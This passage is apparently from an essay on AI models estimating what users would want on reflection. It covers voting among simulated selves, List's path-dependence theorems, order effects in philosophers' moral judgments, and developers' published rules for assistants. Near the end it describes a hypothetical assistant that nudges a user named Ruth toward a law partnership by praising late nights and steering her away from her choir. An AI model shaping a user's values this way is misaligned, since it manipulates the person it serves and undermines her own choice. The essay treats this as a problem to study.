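The voting rules would matter a great deal. Suppose Omar's ten simulated selves become his parliament, with six for the job and four against. Under majority rule, the six win and have no reason to offer the four anything. Suppose instead that the parliament decides by drawing one member's vote at random. The six then have a 60% chance of winning and the four a 40% chance. Each group rates getting its way at 10 and losing at 0, so the draw is worth 6 to the first group and 4 to the second.

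Someone now proposes that Omar take the job for two years, spend every August with his family, and then come home. If the first group rates this plan 8 and the second rates it 5, both prefer it to the draw. Omar's selves haven't changed, but he would move abroad for good under one rule and come home after two years under the other. Muehlhauser and Williamson don't say which rule to use.

They also leave open who gets a seat. They note that choosing members at random could lead to "a vote by the mad" if most of the possible paths would drive a person insane. Subtler biases are easier to overlook. If the assistant runs five more simulations that differ only in which business book Omar reads, the career side may gain five seats without any new reason for going abroad. Giving one seat to each distinct outlook would avoid this, but someone would have to decide when two outlooks are distinct, and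 a view reached by only one path in a thousand would count as much as one reached by most paths.

Another commenter asked why anyone should accept a parliament within one person when people don't accept voting as the final way to compare different people's welfare. The comparison is fair, since Omar at 60 and Omar at 35 may not rate things on the same scale, and Helen's two future selves may not either. The members also haven't lived one another's lives, so the Omar who stayed may be wrong about what living abroad is like. Muehlhauser and Williamson also worry that accurate simulations might be beings we have moral duties to, though this is less pressing for an assistant that only estimates what Omar would conclude.

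For an assistant, the parliament may be most useful before anyone votes. A six-to-four result alone would not help Omar much. It would help him more to learn that most of the simulations that stayed had considered his father's health, or that nearly all of them liked the two-year plan.

### Keeping options open

Yudkowsky advised keeping the acceptable paths open where reflection could go several ways. If Omar does go abroad, he must decide whether to sell his flat or rent it out. Suppose selling would leave him 6,000 better off than renting it out if he never comes back, but buying a similar flat would cost him an extra 30,000 if he does. With a 40% chance of return, selling gains him 0.6 × 6,000 = 3,600 on average and costs him 0.4 × 30,000 = 12,000, so renting it out is clearly better.

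Selling is the better choice only if his chance of returning is below one in six. The four simulations out of ten almost certainly aren't an accurate probability, but the assistant only needs to be fairly confident that the chance is above one in six. The same reasoning favors asking the new employer for a trial period or the old one for unpaid leave.

But waiting can close options too. The employer may withdraw the offer if Omar takes too long, and his father may not be well for many more years. Helen would face the same problem if she put off her decision about a child too long. An assistant that always recommended delay would favor whichever of a person's possible selves benefits from waiting.

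## Does the order of reflection change the answer?

Ten predicted Omars could know the same facts, start from the same wishes and still disagree because they considered the issues in different orders. One might begin with his father's health, make a plan, and then see the job offer as a problem for that plan, while another might begin with the offer. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulations, people reliably agreed only if they took cases in the same order and had other things in common. The philosopher Christian List has worked out when order can make a difference.

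### One statement at a time

List (2004), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, imagines someone who considers a fixed list of statements one by one. The person has an inclination on each statement, which is the verdict they would give if they considered it alone. They follow that inclination unless the statements they have already accepted imply that the new one is true or false. In that case they accept or reject it accordingly, and they never revise earlier verdicts.

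Suppose Omar is inclined to accept three statements:

- I will look after my father.
- If I look after my father, I will not take the job abroad.
- I will take the job abroad.

Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three can't. Omar will accept whichever two he considers first and reject the third, so he rejects each one in two of the six possible orders.

| Statement he considers last | What Omar decides |
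|---|---|
| I will take the job abroad | He stays and looks after his father |
| I will look after my father | He takes the job and leaves his father's care to others |
| If I look after my father, I will not take the job abroad | He plans to do both |

So the job survives in four of the six orders. Omar has the same inclinations in all of them and never reasons badly.

List gives the example of someone who is inclined to think that young people should be free to plan their own lives after school, and that this freedom would rule out compulsory national service. The same person is inclined to think that national service reduces crime, and that this would justify it. If they consider freedom first, they end up against national service. If they consider crime first, they end up in favor of it and deny that young people should be free to plan their own lives.

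### When order matters

List distinguishes strong from weak path dependence. Path dependence is strong if one order leads Omar to accept a statement and another leads him to accept its denial. It is weak if the results differ in any way, for example if he accepts a statement in one order and leaves it open in another.

The kind of path dependence that can occur depends on two properties of his inclinations. His inclinations have "strong consistency" if everything he is inclined to accept could be true at once. They have "deductive closure" if he is also inclined to accept every statement on the list that follows from others he is inclined to accept. List proved that strong path dependence is possible exactly when strong consistency fails. If strong consistency holds, weak path dependence is possible exactly when deductive closure fails.

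Omar could end up accepting a statement in some order if and only if it follows from a group of his inclinations that are consistent with one another. If he considers the members of such a group first, he will accept them all, and then he must accept whatever follows from them. Conversely, everything he accepts is either something he was already inclined to accept or a consequence of things he accepted earlier, so it always follows from inclinations that are consistent with one another.

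Suppose Omar's inclinations can't all be true. Take the largest group of them that fit together, and pick any inclination outside it. It must conflict with the group, or the group could have included it. If Omar considers that inclination first, he accepts it, but if he considers the group first, he has to reject it, which is strong path dependence. If all his inclinations can be true together, no two groups of them can imply opposite things, so he can never reach contradictory results.

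Weak path dependence comes from gaps in a person's inclinations. Suppose Omar is inclined to accept that he will look after his father, and that doing so means living within an hour of him. But if asked on its own whether he would live within an hour of his father, he wouldn't commit himself. He leaves this question open if it comes first, but has to say yes if it comes after the other two. If Omar had no such gaps and no conflicts among his inclinations, he would end up with exactly his original inclinations in every order.

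Few people can be sure that they meet this standard. Omar may never have compared his three statements, and a longer list could contain conflicts that he would notice only by working out what a dozen statements imply together.

### Averaging over orders

Trying every order and averaging the results, to cancel out the effect of order, can mislead an assistant. The job survives in four of the six orders, but so does looking after Omar's father, so it would be misleading to report that Omar leans two to one toward going.

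A worse problem is that the result can change when the assistant records Omar's reasons in more detail, even if Omar himself hasn't changed. Suppose it replaces "I will look after my father" with two statements, "I promised to look after him" and "I keep my promises", and adjusts the conditional to "if I promised to look after him and I keep my promises, I will not take the job abroad". Any three of the four statements fit together, so Omar again drops whichever comes last. The job comes last in 6 of the 24 possible orders, so it now survives in 75% of them, up from 67%.

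In general, if *n* statements conflict only when someone holds all of them, each survives in (*n* − 1)/*n* of the orders. If Omar explained his reason for staying in eight statements instead of one, the total would be ten and the job would survive in 90% of the orders. Spelling out his reason for staying in more detail would therefore make the average favor leaving more strongly.

One problem is that in 6 of the 24 orders Omar drops "I promised to look after him", and so concludes that he never made a promise he remembers making. The assistant could prevent this by always considering settled facts first. The other three statements can then come in six orders, and the job survives in four of them, as it did originally.

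But this fix works only because one of the new statements is a fact. Omar might instead want to stay because he thinks one of his father's children should look after their father, and that it should be him. Both statements are now values, neither obviously comes first, and the job again survives in 18 of 24 orders, so the average depends on how someone counted his beliefs. The assistant could weight each statement by how much Omar cares about it, but then the weights could settle the conflict directly, without averaging over orders.

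### The same choice in different words

The wording of a question can affect what a person thinks about first. In *Framing as Path Dependence*, Gold and List (2004) use List's model to explain framing effects, in which rewording the options changes what people choose.

Their main example is a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a program that would save 200 people and a program with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose to save 200 for certain. Another group chose between the same two programs, described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble.

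On Gold and List's account, a typical participant is inclined to accept two principles. The first is that it isn't worth risking that nobody is saved when you could save some people for certain. The second is that it is unacceptable to condemn some people to certain death when there is a chance that nobody will die. The principles lead to opposite choices between these programs, but the participant may never notice. The word "saved" brings the first principle to mind, and the participant decides by it and stops thinking before reaching the second.

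A framing effect requires both a hidden conflict and two wordings that lead the person to consider things in different orders. Gold and List say that more research is needed on when wordings do this, but they have some evidence from gambles. People tend to prefer playing a gamble with an 80% chance of winning $2 to one with a 20% chance of winning $9, but ask a higher price for the second if they have to sell it. In a study that recorded what people looked at, those who reversed their preferences spent more of their time on the payoffs when setting prices than when choosing.

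The account is plausible but very flexible, since we can nearly always find a pair of principles that would explain a reversal after the fact. It still suggests that an assistant should be careful how it words its questions. "What would you give up by going?" and "What would you give up by staying?" are about the same decision, but they could lead Omar to reflect in different orders.

### Whoever sets the order

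List also shows that whoever sets the order may be able to choose the outcome, if the person's inclinations conflict and whoever sets the order has enough information about them and enough computing power to find an order that leads to that outcome. A friend who wanted Omar to stay would get him talking first about his father, then about why he couldn't do both, and only then about the job. A recruiter would start with the job, and neither would have to lie to Omar or tell him anything new.

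An assistant that extrapolates Omar has to use some order even if it doesn't care where he lives. It might work through his messages from oldest to newest, for example, and so reach his father's illness before the offer. (An assistant that talks him through the decision could also steer his actual reflection this way.)

A parliament of Omar's selves would not escape the problem, even if every member were perfectly consistent. Suppose it has three members, who vote on each statement separately:

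| Member | Look after father? | Would that rule out the job? | Take the job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks he can't do both and would stay | Yes | Yes | No |
| Thinks he can do both | Yes | No | Yes |
| Thinks he can't do both and would go | No | Yes | Yes |

Each column has two yes votes and one no vote. The parliament therefore accepts the same three conflicting statements as the original Omar, although no member accepts all three. If it votes on the columns from left to right and sticks to its earlier decisions, it has to reject the job.

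List proved that order can also matter under rules other than majority voting. If a rule combines the members' verdicts on each statement, counts every member equally and always reaches a decision, its result will depend on the order for some combinations of consistent members. Members may also gain by misrepresenting their views. For example, the member who would go could vote no in the middle column, although he thinks the answer is yes, and the parliament would then be free to take the job.

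### An experiment with philosophers

List's theorems show what could happen to someone with conflicting inclinations, but not how often it happens. We might expect order to affect professional philosophers least, because they spend years examining their views for conflicts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) by giving philosophers and two comparison groups moral dilemmas in different orders.

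In one pair of dilemmas, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, someone can stop it by pushing a man into its path, which will kill him. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*, reports that 73% of philosophers gave both actions the same moral rating when they read Push first, compared with 54% when they read Switch first. Among those with PhDs who worked on ethics, the figures were 75% and 50%. The order effects were about as large for philosophers as for other participants.

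The order also seemed to affect the general principles that philosophers accepted. Near the end of the study, participants gave their view of the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect. Philosophers often use this doctrine to explain why pushing the man is worse than diverting the boxcar. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers accepted it if they had read Switch first, but only 46% if they had read Push first. The study also varied the order of a pair of dilemmas about moral luck, such as whether a drunk driver who hits a girl is more to blame than one who hits a tree. When both pairs came in the order that encouraged people to treat the cases differently, 70% accepted the doctrine, compared with 28% when both came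 in the opposite order.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tried to remove the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They asked half the participants to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others and were less likely to rate the two boxcar cases the same (39% against 54%), so the extra thought influenced their answers.

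It didn't reduce the effect of order. Across all participants, 45% rated Push and Switch the same when Push came first, and 24% did when Switch came first. Philosophers were about as susceptible as the other participants. This was true even of philosophers who already knew the dilemmas, claimed expertise on them, or said their opinions had been stable before the experiment. Framing also had a large effect on philosophers in a version of the disease problem. 79% chose the gamble when the wording was about deaths, compared with 32% when it was about people saved. Participants then saw a similar problem with the opposite wording, and their second answers seemed to shift toward their first, much as List's model would predict.

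The effect on principles did not replicate. In the new study, 59% of philosophers who read Switch first accepted the doctrine of double effect, compared with 62% of those who read the other case first. The new study differed from the old one in several ways, and only 66 philosophers were in conditions close to the original, too few for a useful comparison. So there is good evidence that order affects philosophers' judgments about cases, but mixed evidence that it affects their principles.

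The results are also compatible with most philosophers having stable views. Each person saw the dilemmas in only one order, and a rise from 54% to 73% could occur if about one philosopher in five would have answered differently in the other order. The participants thought for a minute or two, while an extrapolated Omar might think for months. Longer reflection might remove the effect, though the 2015 results give no particular reason to expect it.

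Order mattered much more for Switch than for Push. On a scale where 7 means extremely bad, the average rating of Switch rose from 3.2 when it came first to 4.2 when it came second, while the rating of Push fell only from 5.5 to 5.2. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that order changes only judgments of actions that people normally find acceptable, and only when the case comes immediately after one in which they find the action unacceptable. The ratings generally fit this claim, though the small change for Push suggests that it has exceptions.

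List's model doesn't predict this asymmetry, because it treats every inclination as equally easy to overrule. Someone who has just approved of diverting the boxcar doesn't usually then approve of pushing the man. Similarly, if Omar is much surer that he should look after his father than that he should take the job, he probably won't abandon his father just because he thought about him last.

### Going back

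Omar doesn't have to follow List's rule. When he notices that his statements conflict, he can reconsider the first one. Order would still matter if he adopted the opposite rule and always kept the newest statement while dropping an earlier one. To avoid that, he would have to look at all three statements together and decide which he could most easily give up. He might find two equally hard to give up, much like the ties in the simulations of reflective equilibrium, but his answer would at least depend on what he cares about.

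People don't seem to do this automatically. The philosophers in the 2012 study had read every version of every dilemma before they gave their view of double effect, and the order still seemed to influence them. A reader suggested telling philosophers about the effect and letting them reconsider. Schwitzgebel replied that this might well reduce the effect, but might also strengthen it by making them keener to be consistent. Nielsen and Rehbeck's results with lotteries are more encouraging, since most participants revised their choices after someone pointed out a conflict.

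Going back is much harder when the order is one of experiences instead of arguments. Suppose Omar spends two years abroad and then two years looking after his father, or does the same things the other way round. He will have had both experiences either way. But if he goes abroad first, he may get used to his freedom and resent losing it. If he looks after his father first, the office rivalries abroad may seem trivial after months of hospital visits. He can reread an argument and try to judge it afresh, but he can't return to his father as someone who never left. Sobel's point about first kisses applies to most of the experiences that shape a life. (The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since an argument someone hears at 19 can also change them for good.)

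List's theorems don't cover this kind of path dependence, because they hold a person's inclinations fixed while the order varies, and experiences change those inclinations. Even if Omar's views were perfectly consistent, so that the order of arguments made no difference to his conclusions, what he came to want might still depend on which experiences he had first.

An assistant could rerun its model of Omar with the two years abroad first in one simulation and last in another, though Omar himself can live them in only one order. But it would have to predict how those years would change him, which is far harder than reordering three statements. And if the two simulated Omars disagreed, each might recheck his reasoning and find no mistake.

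### Responses to the problem

A cautious assistant could act only on conclusions that hold in every order. None of Omar's three statements does, since each is sometimes last. But in all six orders he either takes the job or looks after his father, so the assistant could warn him against a plan that does neither, such as turning down the job and then moving to another distant city for lower rent. This test also depends less than averaging does on how the assistant divides up his reasons. The job fails the test because Omar doesn't take it in at least one order, however many statements the assistant uses for his promise.

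But a whim can change the test's result. Suppose Omar has a passing inclination to buy the dealer's car at any price. If an order puts that inclination first, he accepts the 19% loan, so the orders no longer all lead him to refuse it. The assistant could ignore orders that put whims before serious commitments, but it would need to know which are which. Requiring unanimity can also produce a stalemate, as List notes about groups, and Omar's employer won't wait indefinitely.

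Another response is to let Omar choose the order. List's rule makes most sense when some statements have priority over others, and Omar may believe that family duties come before ambitions. But if he understands that the last statement will be rejected, choosing the order amounts to choosing what to give up. If he doesn't understand this, he could give up his father's care just by listing it last. It would be simpler to show him the three statements, explain why they conflict, and ask which one he doubts most. He might say the conditional, because his father has always wanted to live somewhere warmer and could come too.

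Choosing the order makes more sense for experiences. If the firm hires every year and Omar's father is 81, Omar has a good reason to look after him first, because he can't do it later. This order may still change what Omar wants, but he would have chosen it for a reason he can understand now.

The assistant could also accept that several answers are equally good. But some orders of reflection end in a mistake, so an answer isn't as good as the others just because some order leads to it. If Omar's father needs help every day and can't travel, the orders that end with Omar planning to do both are wishful thinking. The assistant can discard those, which leaves going and staying. Even these may not be equally good, because Omar may care far more about one than the other, and List's model can't represent that.

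If Omar has looked at everything together, gone back over it on different days, and still finds either choice acceptable, the assistant has no basis for saying he really wants one of them. It can help him carry out whichever he picks. It shouldn't run the extrapolation once, in whatever order his files are in, and tell him the result is what he would want.

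## Who decides how the extrapolation is done?

An assistant that reads Omar's files in a particular order has already made a choice for him, and extrapolation requires several other choices too. Suppose Ingrid's brother Lars asks her for an $8,000 loan to keep his café open. He never repaid the $3,000 he borrowed five years ago, and they have barely spoken since. Ingrid has told her assistant at different times that she wishes she were more forgiving and that she wishes she could say no to her family. Now she asks it what she would decide if she thought the loan through properly. To answer, the assistant needs a setting for each of these:

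| Choice | One reasonable setting | Another reasonable setting |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts to add | The café's accounts and Lars's record with lenders | The same, plus a vivid picture of his family losing its income |
| How long she can reflect | A weekend | A year |
| Which trait to change | She finds it easier to say no | She is more forgiving |
| How to weigh conflicting results | Count every simulated Ingrid equally | Count those closest to her present values more |
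| When to stop early | When she first reaches a decision | When new arguments no longer change her decision |

The settings in the middle column probably lead her to refuse, and those on the right probably lead her to lend. Changing a single row can be enough to change her decision. Suppose every simulated Ingrid agrees that Lars has a 40% chance of repaying her, so the loan would cost her 0.6 × 8,000 = $4,800 on average. The benefit to their relationship is worth $2,000 to the Ingrid who finds it easier to say no, so she refuses, and $7,000 to the more forgiving one, so she lends.

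Averaging the two gives $4,500, so she should refuse. If the assistant gives the forgiving Ingrid 60% of the weight instead of half, the figure rises to $5,000 and she should lend, even though nothing about Lars or the café has changed. Ingrid expressed both wishes, so the assistant can't defend either answer just by saying it used her own ideals. If it only tells her "you would want to help him", she won't know that the answer depended on a choice about how to weight those wishes.

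### What could justify one procedure over another?

Carlsmith considers whether a justification could come from something independent of the person's attitudes, from their current attitudes, or from the attitudes they would have if idealized. He finds problems with all three.

Full information is the best candidate for a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. If Ingrid knew everything, she would have no reason to wait for new information before deciding. But this argument covers only the first row of the table. Carlsmith asks why an idealized self should also have more empathy, and we can't answer that by appealing to the facts. Standards borrowed from science, such as a preference for simple theories, would need a different justification here. Scientists have reason to favor simplicity if simple theories tend to be true, but on the view Carlsmith is examining, there is no independent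 truth about what Ingrid should want.

Another standard of this kind would exclude any influence that would have worked regardless of its message. If a brilliant speaker could talk Ingrid into anything, his talking her into lending shouldn't count. This standard rules out crude brainwashing, but it also seems to rule out her love for Lars, since she would probably have loved any brother she grew up with.

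The alternative is to use the procedure Ingrid favors now. That makes the standard hers, but she may be as torn about the procedure as she is about the loan. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting method to vote on it using the best method. She may also favor a bad procedure, since some people would happily fix their convictions early and then avoid evidence against them.

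Even a sensible method of reasoning can have consequences that the person using it rejects. Suppose Ingrid believes that she should reason about money as if her relatives were strangers, and then sees that this would mean refusing to pay her sister's hospital bill. She could reasonably doubt the method as a result. If the assistant treats her initial view of the method as final, she can't correct the method when it conflicts with what she cares about.

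Working out what a wiser Ingrid would favor requires a procedure, so it doesn't help to reply that she wouldn't favor a bad one. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies spending a thousand years checking each step. He then wonders why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, a billion years, or another layer of checkers, and wherever he stops, nobody has checked the last layer.

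Accepting any procedure that produces a self who approves of it would stop the regress, but that test is far too easy to pass. The simulated Ingrid will probably be glad of the change whether the assistant makes her more forgiving or firmer. Carlsmith points out that someone who could brainwash him into caring only about paperclips could probably also get him to regard the brainwashing as "seeing the light". Disapproval is more informative, since a self who condemns the process that produced it gives us a good reason to distrust that process.

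A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith, who gives no idealized self final authority, thinks the friend could simply reject that self. A reader of the essay adds that people who are confident in a value have more to lose by deferring to a procedure they barely understand. So Ingrid might let an extrapolation influence her decision about the loan, where she is torn, but not about whether to keep a promise to her daughter.

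### A procedure that asks for a better one

Yudkowsky doesn't expect programmers to get the extrapolation procedure right the first time. He wants them to write a starting procedure that is good enough to work out which procedure people would want, and then let that one replace it. He compares this to building an AI that is just smart enough to improve its own code.

Ingrid's assistant could start with a cautious rule, such as correcting her factual mistakes and drawing only conclusions that she would readily accept. It would use this rule to work out how she wants it to treat her two wishes before considering the loan. The starting rule would only need to work well for questions about method, not for decisions about loans.

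Yudkowsky leaves many rules he likes out of the starting procedure because they are guesses and some would be hard to remove later. For example, if a rule required people to compromise, they would have to compromise on how to abolish it. He noticed this problem in his own proposal within two days and revised it. An assistant that changed its method only when every simulated Ingrid agreed could get stuck in much the same way.

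But someone still has to write the starting procedure. As Yudkowsky puts it, "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." He accepts that different satisfactory starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard, and this doesn't trouble him much as long as the result is a good world to live in. For Ingrid, the starting procedure could decide the outcome. If it makes her more forgiving before she chooses which trait should count, she will probably choose forgiveness. The final procedure can then have the same bias as the first and still be the best by its own standard.

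Yudkowsky also discusses a safeguard he calls the Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no before the AI acted on it. He worries that a judge might veto a good future because it was unfamiliar. For example, many Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by the interracial marriages of 2000.

An assistant's user can be a better judge than this, because she can ask for reasons, look at the result more than once and change her mind later. But a veto protects Ingrid only from results that look wrong to her. "Lend him the money" and "turn him down" would both look reasonable, so she might accept whichever the assistant showed her.

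### Letting the present self choose

Horne (2022), the philosopher who invented Greenie, considers two ways to handle having several ideal selves. In the democratic one, they all vote. Suppose nine fully informed and consistent Ingrids rank three options: lending Lars the $8,000, refusing, or giving him $2,000 to keep.

| Ideal selves | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
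| 4 | Lend | Give | Refuse |
| 3 | Refuse | Give | Lend |
| 2 | Give | Refuse | Lend |

If the option with the most first choices wins, Ingrid should lend. But five of the nine rank lending last, so it would lose a straight vote against either refusing or giving. The Borda count uses the whole ranking, with two points for a first choice and one for a second. Under this method, giving wins with 11 points, while lending and refusing get 8 each.

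Horne thinks some voting method could probably solve the technical problems, but objects that Ingrid might learn the result and feel no inclination to follow it, because the selves who voted for it could have had conflicting reasons. One self might want to give Lars the money to make peace with him, and another to be rid of him. Horne also objects that ordinary people could never do the calculation, though that matters less if an assistant can do it for them.

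Horne prefers a model based on trusteeship, in which Ingrid should do what one ideal self would want her to do, the one she would choose to be if she could see all the candidates. A trustee uses their own judgment on someone's behalf, unlike a delegate, who only passes on instructions. So the present Ingrid chooses whom to trust, and the self she chooses may then disagree with her about Lars.

This again gives the final say to the person whose mistakes needed correcting. Horne replies that Ingrid can't bring the old mistakes back by choosing among the idealized candidates, because they all know the facts and reason without error. This is a good reply if the candidates are that good, but it leaves her choice almost entirely free. Horne accepts that Greenie might look at the eco-terrorist and feel she had found what she was looking for all along.

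The model also assumes that Ingrid would make a definite choice if she saw all her ideal selves. Horne acknowledges that the original problem remains if she wouldn't, and that she might well choose differently if she saw them in a different order or mood. Once she has chosen, though, she can't simply switch. If she trusts the forgiving Ingrid and lends the money, an ideal self she consults a month later has to take account of the loan and the commitment behind it.

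Horne points out that people already reason somewhat like this. They pick role models, or turn down a powerful job because they don't want to become the kind of person who succeeds in it. An assistant could help by describing a few of the people Ingrid might become and asking which one she would trust with the decision. But the assistant would have to choose which people to describe and how to describe them. If it called one Ingrid "generous" and another "hardened", it would have more or less made the choice for her.

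### What developers' published rules say

In practice, the companies that train assistants make many of these choices. Anthropic trains its AI model Claude using *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes the values and behavior the company wants from Claude. Carlsmith was one of two lead authors on the version published in January (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026).

Anthropic wants Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. It considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person "would endorse on reflection" relying on it in that way. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but if they have said they want to improve, Claude should take that into account. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person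 having other sources of support.

This makes endorsement on reflection part of an actual assistant's instructions, but the phrase doesn't specify how long the person reflects or which of their traits count. Anthropic partly fills this gap with what it calls humanity's accumulated wisdom that flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation are harmful, and that moralizing is disrespectful. These are value judgments, as Carlsmith's argument would lead us to expect, and most users would probably share them. Anthropic also tells Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, and not to assume too much about what they "really" want.

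OpenAI addresses extrapolation more directly in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. It announced a new version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In the main passage, quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI wants its models to consider how a user might respond to new information, overlooked consequences, or a chance to think more carefully. For instance, someone about to send an angry email might regret it on reflection, and the model can point this out. But the user still decides, and the model shouldn't act as though its prediction of what they would conclude had settled the matter.

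According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI wants its models to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. It has added guidance on how models should use memories and past conversations to understand a user's preferences.

Both companies therefore treat a prediction about what the user would think on reflection mainly as a reason to raise something with the user, which is close to leaving the choice with the present self. The assistant still has to choose what to raise. Ingrid's assistant could remind her that she wanted to be more forgiving, or that she wanted to say no more often, and the reminder it gives first may influence her. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and don't show a model what to do in hard cases like this. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human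 intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the new Spec.

Users have limited power over these rules. Anthropic generally wants Claude to trust the company most, then operators (businesses that build products on Claude), then users. The order isn't strict, since users have some protections that operators can't remove, and Anthropic wants Claude to refuse unethical requests, even from the company. Operators can change Claude's default behavior within Anthropic's limits and stop users from changing it back. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, notes that the constitution's values override any other instructions from Anthropic or a user, and asks who else may have a role in shaping those values.

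OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries. Developers direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. Users can explicitly override some of the Spec's principles, but not the highest-level ones. The October revision moved a rule about controlling and reporting an action's side effects from the highest level to one that users can override.

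Both companies expect to keep revising their documents. Anthropic says parts of its current thinking may later look "deeply wrong". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an earlier change to its Spec on August 18, so OpenAI revised it twice within eleven weeks. Most revisions won't affect Ingrid, but a change to how a model interprets her past remarks could change its estimate of what she would want on reflection, even if she hasn't changed.

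### Users, companies and public rules

The best argument for letting users choose the procedure is that every procedure contains value judgments, and they have to live with the results. Ingrid knows things about her quarrel with Lars that she has never typed into a computer. She can also question the method when she dislikes a result, as she did with the hospital bill.

But she also has a stake in the answer. If she has already decided to refuse, she can try different settings until a wiser Ingrid agrees with her, then tell Lars she thought about it carefully. An assistant can make this harder by running both reasonable settings and reporting that they disagree. Hearing "this depends on whether you would rather be more forgiving or firmer" would tell her more than either answer alone. But most people probably won't adjust five settings before asking for advice, so the default settings will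 often determine the answer.

The developer writes the default, for good reasons. Users can't build a procedure from scratch, and a company with millions of users can notice that a setting makes people more isolated, for example, and correct it for everyone. Anthropic says Claude should trust it most because it has primary responsibility for Claude.

Anthropic has a financial conflict of interest here. It describes commercial success as central to its mission, and it also says that it doesn't want Claude to encourage reliance that isn't in a user's genuine interest. It may well mean both. But when it designs a test for whether users would endorse their reliance on Claude, it earns more if the answer is yes.

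Operators may have more specific conflicts of interest. Anthropic tells Claude to follow unusual restrictions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them and the potential for harm is low. An airline might forbid its assistant to discuss the weather, so that customers don't take its remarks as a forecast of delays. A bank might similarly limit its assistant to discussing the bank's own products. If Ingrid asked that assistant how she could help Lars, it might describe personal loans at length without mentioning that she could give him a small gift.

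Public rules could limit these conflicts. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for a clear public framework for how AI should behave, and for AI that more people can "understand, and help shape". Publishing the rules lets outsiders compare them with what the models do, though the company can still rewrite them.

If the rules were made outside the company, neither the developer nor the user would be the judge in their own case. Such rules could also bind every developer, so that a company that refused to bias its extrapolations toward its own products wouldn't lose money to one that did. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, urge Anthropic to base its undefined ethical terms on human rights law, which would give outsiders a standard that the company can't change. Human rights law would be most useful for questions such as privacy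 and coercion. It couldn't determine whether Ingrid should become more forgiving, and we shouldn't want it to. Governments also have interests, and a government that could define what its citizens would want on reflection might conclude that they would want to obey it.

Yudkowsky suggests a way for programmers to check their own fairness. He asks what advice he would give terrorists who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future, then tries to follow it himself. A developer could similarly ask what rules it would want a rival to follow if it distrusted that rival's values and business model. The developer would probably want the rival to show users which settings it used, let them choose among their own ideals, and never count buying more of the rival's product as part of what they would want.

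Those rules suggest a reasonable way to divide control. Ingrid decides which of her wishes about herself should count, because nobody else has a better claim to decide that. The developer supplies a default and explains it, and the law forbids extrapolations that favor the assistant's seller. If an update changes the default, the developer should tell Ingrid what changed and let her keep the old setting.

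## What if the assistant changes the person it is extrapolating?

Even if Ingrid keeps her old settings, she may change, perhaps partly because of her assistant. Ruth, for example, is a 31-year-old lawyer who talks to her assistant every day. She likes her work, sings in a choir, and is unsure how much of her life to give to each. The assistant estimates that with more thought she would want to become a partner at her firm, so it congratulates her on late nights at the office and suggests skipping rehearsals before a hearing. Two years later, she wants the partnership more than anything. The assistant's estimate has come true, but perhaps only because the assistant acted on it.

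Telling people what they want can change what they want. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) cites an experiment in which researchers secretly altered participants' recorded answers, and many participants then changed their views to match the false record. An assistant that tells Ruth "you would want the partnership" could have the same effect.

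An assistant can also influence people through what it does for them. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) point out in *The Intercepted Self* that an assistant acting for someone helps create the circumstances in which that person then acts. If it fills Ruth's evenings with client dinners, she will get to know her clients better and the other singers less well.

A developer could measure this influence with an experiment. Suppose the assistant predicts that 1,000 users will want a promotion within two years, then encourages a random half of them and avoids the subject with the rest. If 70% of the encouraged users come to want a promotion and 40% of the others do, the encouragement raised the share by about 30 percentage points. That would show the assistant's average influence on people like Ruth, but not what Ruth herself would have wanted without it.

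### How much do assistants shift people's values?

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured the effect of a conversation that wasn't meant to persuade anyone. They asked 200 American adults to read a stranger's dilemma, write advice, and then rate from 1 to 6 how much they resembled each of 19 short descriptions of people. Everyone did this three times with different dilemmas, one about a better-paid job in a city where the person's partner didn't want to live. Before giving their second piece of advice, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The researchers told the chatbots to help people think and never to recommend a decision, and didn't mention any values in the instructions.

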